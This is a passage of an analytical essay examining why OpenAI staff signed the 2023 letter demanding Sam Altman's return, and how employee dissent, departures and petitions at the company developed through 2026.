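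About two-thirds of the company had therefore signed by early morning. Staff had spent the weekend preparing for something like this. *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*, a Business Insider article, describes employees cancelling Thanksgiving plans and packing into backyards around the Bay Area to give speeches about what to do next. Brockman said so many people signed at once that Google Docs crashed. Many of them had probably decided before they saw the text. But people who have spent two days in each other's homes also find it hard to refuse, so the speed is about equally consistent with conviction and with pressure from colleagues.

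Murati signed the letter first, other executives were among the early names, and she called it "our petition" in a text to Microsoft's Kevin Scott, so it was not purely a spontaneous effort by junior staff. Altman also knew about it and was consulted about when to use it. In messages from between Sunday evening and Monday morning, which Field reported from the trial, he asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. She answered that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". They may have been discussing an earlier draft.

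Executives had also shaped what staff believed about the firing. Engadget reported that Lightcap told them in a memo that the cause was "a breakdown in communication", not malfeasance or anything to do with safety. If Altman and Brockman also made the "evil coup" phone calls that McCauley described, that was campaigning rather than coercion, but many signers had heard mainly one side.

Shontell's claim that an investment firm helped draft the letter is harder to rely on. She presented it as her understanding and named neither the firm nor her source. Thrive was one of three investors she thought had the most to lose, but she did not say it was the firm involved. Even if she was right, help from an investor's lawyer or adviser would be better evidence of the investor's motives than of those of the 747 people who signed.

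### The people who did not sign

Staff pressed at least one person, Sutskever, to change sides. The pressure on him grew over the weekend, according to people who spoke to The Irish Times. But he was a director and had the power to reverse the decision. Any pressure on ordinary researchers is less well documented.

The best account comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who refused to sign. He worked on Superalignment, the team that Sutskever and Jan Leike led to find ways of controlling superhuman AI. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises what Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024. He said that there was pressure to sign and that he agreed the board should resign, but he objected to details of the letter, in particular that it did not call for the new board to be independent. The signers had asked for two "lead independent directors", so he presumably wanted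 more than that. His case shows that not everyone who didn't sign supported the board.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner within months, which Mowshowitz treats as part of a pattern. He argues that if a large share of the people who refused to sign were gone six months later, many others probably signed to protect themselves, and the 95% approval "becomes meaningless".

This argument does not show that refusing to sign was dangerous, because that would require evidence that non-signers left at a higher rate than signers with similar views. By Monday evening 23 people had not signed, but a few of them probably signed later, since Field puts the total at more than 750. Some of the rest may have been ill or on leave. Mowshowitz names only one holdout, Aschenbrenner, and doesn't say how many of the others had left. Signers were leaving too. Sutskever and Murati had gone by the end of September 2024,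 and Campbell left that winter.

Even a higher departure rate among non-signers would have an innocent explanation. Someone who disliked the company's direction enough to refuse a letter that nearly everyone else had signed would be more likely to quit anyway, as Mowshowitz accepts. Aschenbrenner was fired, so his case is better evidence of retaliation than a resignation would be. He says that before firing him, OpenAI questioned him about his team's loyalty to the company and his own activity during the board crisis. But he also says OpenAI told him that the reason he was being fired, rather than just warned, was a memo on poor security that he had shared with the board. The company's official grounds included leaking. By his own account, then, his not signing the letter was at most a background cause of his firing.

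Staff signed the letter on 20 November, and Aschenbrenner was not fired until the following year, so his firing can explain the signatures only if staff already expected something like it. Helen Toner said that people were afraid to go against Altman, and a later letter offers some support for this. In June 2024, six months after nearly the whole company had signed the letter demanding Altman's return, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published a letter that criticised those companies and called for a "right to warn" the public about risks. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and all four current ones signed anonymously.

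Fear of being missing from the list is most plausible as a motive for the last 240 or so signers, though many of them may have been asleep when the letter first went round. When the list had 505 names, 265 people were absent and none of them stood out. By the time it had 747, anyone with a staff directory could have identified the 23 holdouts. The first 500 signers were also taking some risk, because the directors they had just called incompetent were still in charge. Their signatures are better evidence of real support, unless a manager or friends were pressing them to sign.

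### What one signature was worth

Altman could return even if an employee who wanted him back did not sign. If one more signature raised the chance of his return by 0.1 percentage points, an employee with $1 million at stake would gain $1,000 in expectation by signing (0.001 × $1 million). A technical employee on $925,000 a year earns that in a little over two hours.

Even 0.1 points is a high estimate. If each of the 747 signatures had added that much, the letter would have raised the chance of Altman's return by about 75 points, close to the most anyone could claim for it. So the Thrive offer gave staff a strong reason to hope the letter succeeded but only a weak reason to sign it. Someone who cared only about the payout could have left the signing to others.

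The same arithmetic weakens the mission motive. Suppose a signer believed that Altman's return would make it one percentage point more likely that AGI goes well. One signature then improves those odds by 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. But the benefit goes to everyone, not just the signer. If eight billion people stood to gain, a 1-in-100,000 chance would be worth as much on average as helping 80,000 people for certain. An employee who reasoned this way had a strong reason to sign, but most people, even at OpenAI, probably don't decide whether to sign petitions this way.

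By contrast, an employee who doesn't sign bears the whole risk of that choice. For example, an employee might have thought Altman had a 50% chance of returning, and that if he did, a non-signer had a 2% chance of losing their job and $1 million of unvested equity. Not signing would then have an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $10,000, which is ten times what the same employee would expect to gain by helping to bring Altman back. The 2% is invented, and an employee who trusted Altman not to hold a grudge would put it at zero. But even a small fear of being punished for not signing can outweigh a large stake in the outcome, and as more people sign, that fear grows and each new signature has less influence.

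Staff signing at two in the morning were unlikely to be calculating whether their own signature would change the outcome. People often vote and sign petitions when one more vote or name will hardly matter, because they are angry or want to stand with their friends. If one signature hardly matters, attachment to colleagues and leaders is a stronger reason to sign than money, since a person can express attachment by signing whether or not the signature changes anything.

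Each signature also lowered the value of staying at OpenAI, which made the next signature more likely. Suppose an employee with no view on Altman thinks staying is worth $1 million if nobody leaves, and that this value falls in proportion to the share of colleagues who go. If a job at Microsoft is worth $500,000 to them, they will prefer Microsoft once more than half the company, or 385 people, seems to be leaving. The letter had passed 385 signatures before most of the public had heard of it.

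It is best for each employee to stay if the others stay and to leave if they leave, so what people believe about their colleagues can tip the whole company either way. As in a prisoner's dilemma, everyone can do what is best for themselves and end up worse off, but in a true prisoner's dilemma leaving would be best whatever the others did. The argument explains readiness to leave better than it explains signing, because a signature committed nobody to leaving and the letter was meant to keep everyone at OpenAI.

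### Would they have gone?

Microsoft took the possibility of hiring OpenAI's staff seriously. Its executives had estimated that taking them in would cost $25 billion, and Scott had publicly promised to match their pay. Nadella testified on 11 May 2026 that he had offered to create an AI project for Altman, Brockman and any employees who left. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Nadella did this to keep OpenAI from collapsing and Microsoft from losing its investment.

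An offer made for that reason is a fallback, and the same executives were also working to get Altman back into OpenAI. GeekWire reported a text thread from that month in which Nadella, Altman, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, discussed candidates for a new OpenAI board. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google Cloud. They would have had little reason to be so particular about OpenAI's directors if they expected the company to be left with almost no staff. Altman, who was supposed to run the new unit, told the jury that he would have had a "much easier life" at Microsoft but went back because he cared about the mission and the people.

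The directors settled before anyone had to decide whether to leave, so the number who would have left is unknown. The dozens who reportedly announced on Sunday night that they were quitting, before Microsoft had publicly offered them anything, were probably serious. Many others might have followed them, for the reasons in the $500,000 example. But leaving would have meant giving up unvested equity, and perhaps vested equity too, in reliance on promises that Microsoft had not put into a contract. Because no signer had to do this, the threat does not show that signers cared more about Altman, or about the mission, than about their money.

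### Leaving and protesting, 2024–2025

Some staff did make sacrifices later. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would build AGI responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he understood from the paperwork that he would lose his vested equity by refusing. Mowshowitz reports that Aschenbrenner likewise turned down equity worth close to $1 million because OpenAI would let him keep it only if he signed its exit documents.

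Other departures are weaker evidence. Leike left in May 2024 saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger announced her own departure soon afterwards, with criticisms of her own, according to Fortune (2024). Fortune (2025) described an "exodus" of safety researchers by the time another, Steven Adler, announced that he had left. There is no reason to doubt what they said about safety, but a researcher can leave OpenAI for a rival without giving up much, and Leike now works at Anthropic. These people also came mostly from teams dedicated to AI risk, so their departures reveal little about what engineers or sales staff cared about.

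In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit, accusing OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them. OpenAI was then planning a restructuring that would have removed the nonprofit's control, and it needed to restructure by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion investment. Less than two weeks later, nine former employees joined an open letter asking two state attorneys general to intervene (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). Four of the nine were not among the twelve, so at least sixteen former staff publicly opposed the plan. OpenAI replied that the restructuring would make its nonprofit stronger.

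Any of the sixteen who still held equity were risking its value, and at least one, Markov, said he was doing so. But none of them still had a job at OpenAI to lose, and there were only sixteen of them. Campbell's case is the most useful because she signed the 2023 letter and is almost certainly one of the twelve. That letter drove out most of a nonprofit board, yet less than two years later she was asking a court to protect the nonprofit's control over the company. For her, at least, signing did not mean putting the mission second.

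### Staff actions in 2026

Current employees became bolder in 2026, and some criticised Brockman, whose return the signers had demanded along with Altman's. He and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group backing pro-AI candidates for Congress, and the group said the couple would give another $25 million. Employees saw the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. In June Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor, credited the staff with his backing down.

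In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival organisation, the Guardrails Alliance. This is better evidence of conviction than a signature, because it cost them money and stricter rules could lower the value of their shares. The sum is small for a company where some people had each sold $30 million of shares, but it suggests that these employees' loyalty to OpenAI's leaders had limits.

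The same month, staff across the industry signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) counts 394 signatures from OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an earlier count of 350, or 3.3% of the 10,473 people LinkedIn listed as OpenAI staff. With 394 signatures the share is 3.8%, compared with 97% for the 2023 letter.

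The petition's signers took little risk. OpenAI endorsed it, and the company's chief scientist and chief research officer both signed. The petition did not yet ask any company to slow down, so the threat to anyone's equity was remote. Still, approval from the top and a public list of names did not create enough pressure to bring in the other 96%. In 2023 staff also believed that their company might collapse within days, and by Monday afternoon a missing name was conspicuous, unlike on the petition, which almost all staff left unsigned.

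OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in October 2026. They deny acting outside the company's norms. They wrote to its safety committees that staff had been able to disagree openly until the handling of their dismissal made former colleagues afraid to speak. Their account of that earlier openness counts a little against the idea that OpenAI employees had been living in fear since 2023, but none of the three worked there when the 2023 letter circulated. They ended their message with the slogan that staff had posted in support of Altman's return, that OpenAI is nothing without its people.

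The workforce has changed so much that all of these comparisons are limited. OpenAI now has nearly fourteen times as many employees as in November 2023. Even if all 770 had stayed, they would make up only about 7% of the current staff, so most of the people who signed the petition or fell out with Brockman probably had no part in the letter. Many of those who were there in 2023 have since been able to sell shares, and an employee who is already rich risks less by acting on principle than one who is two weeks away from a first big payout.
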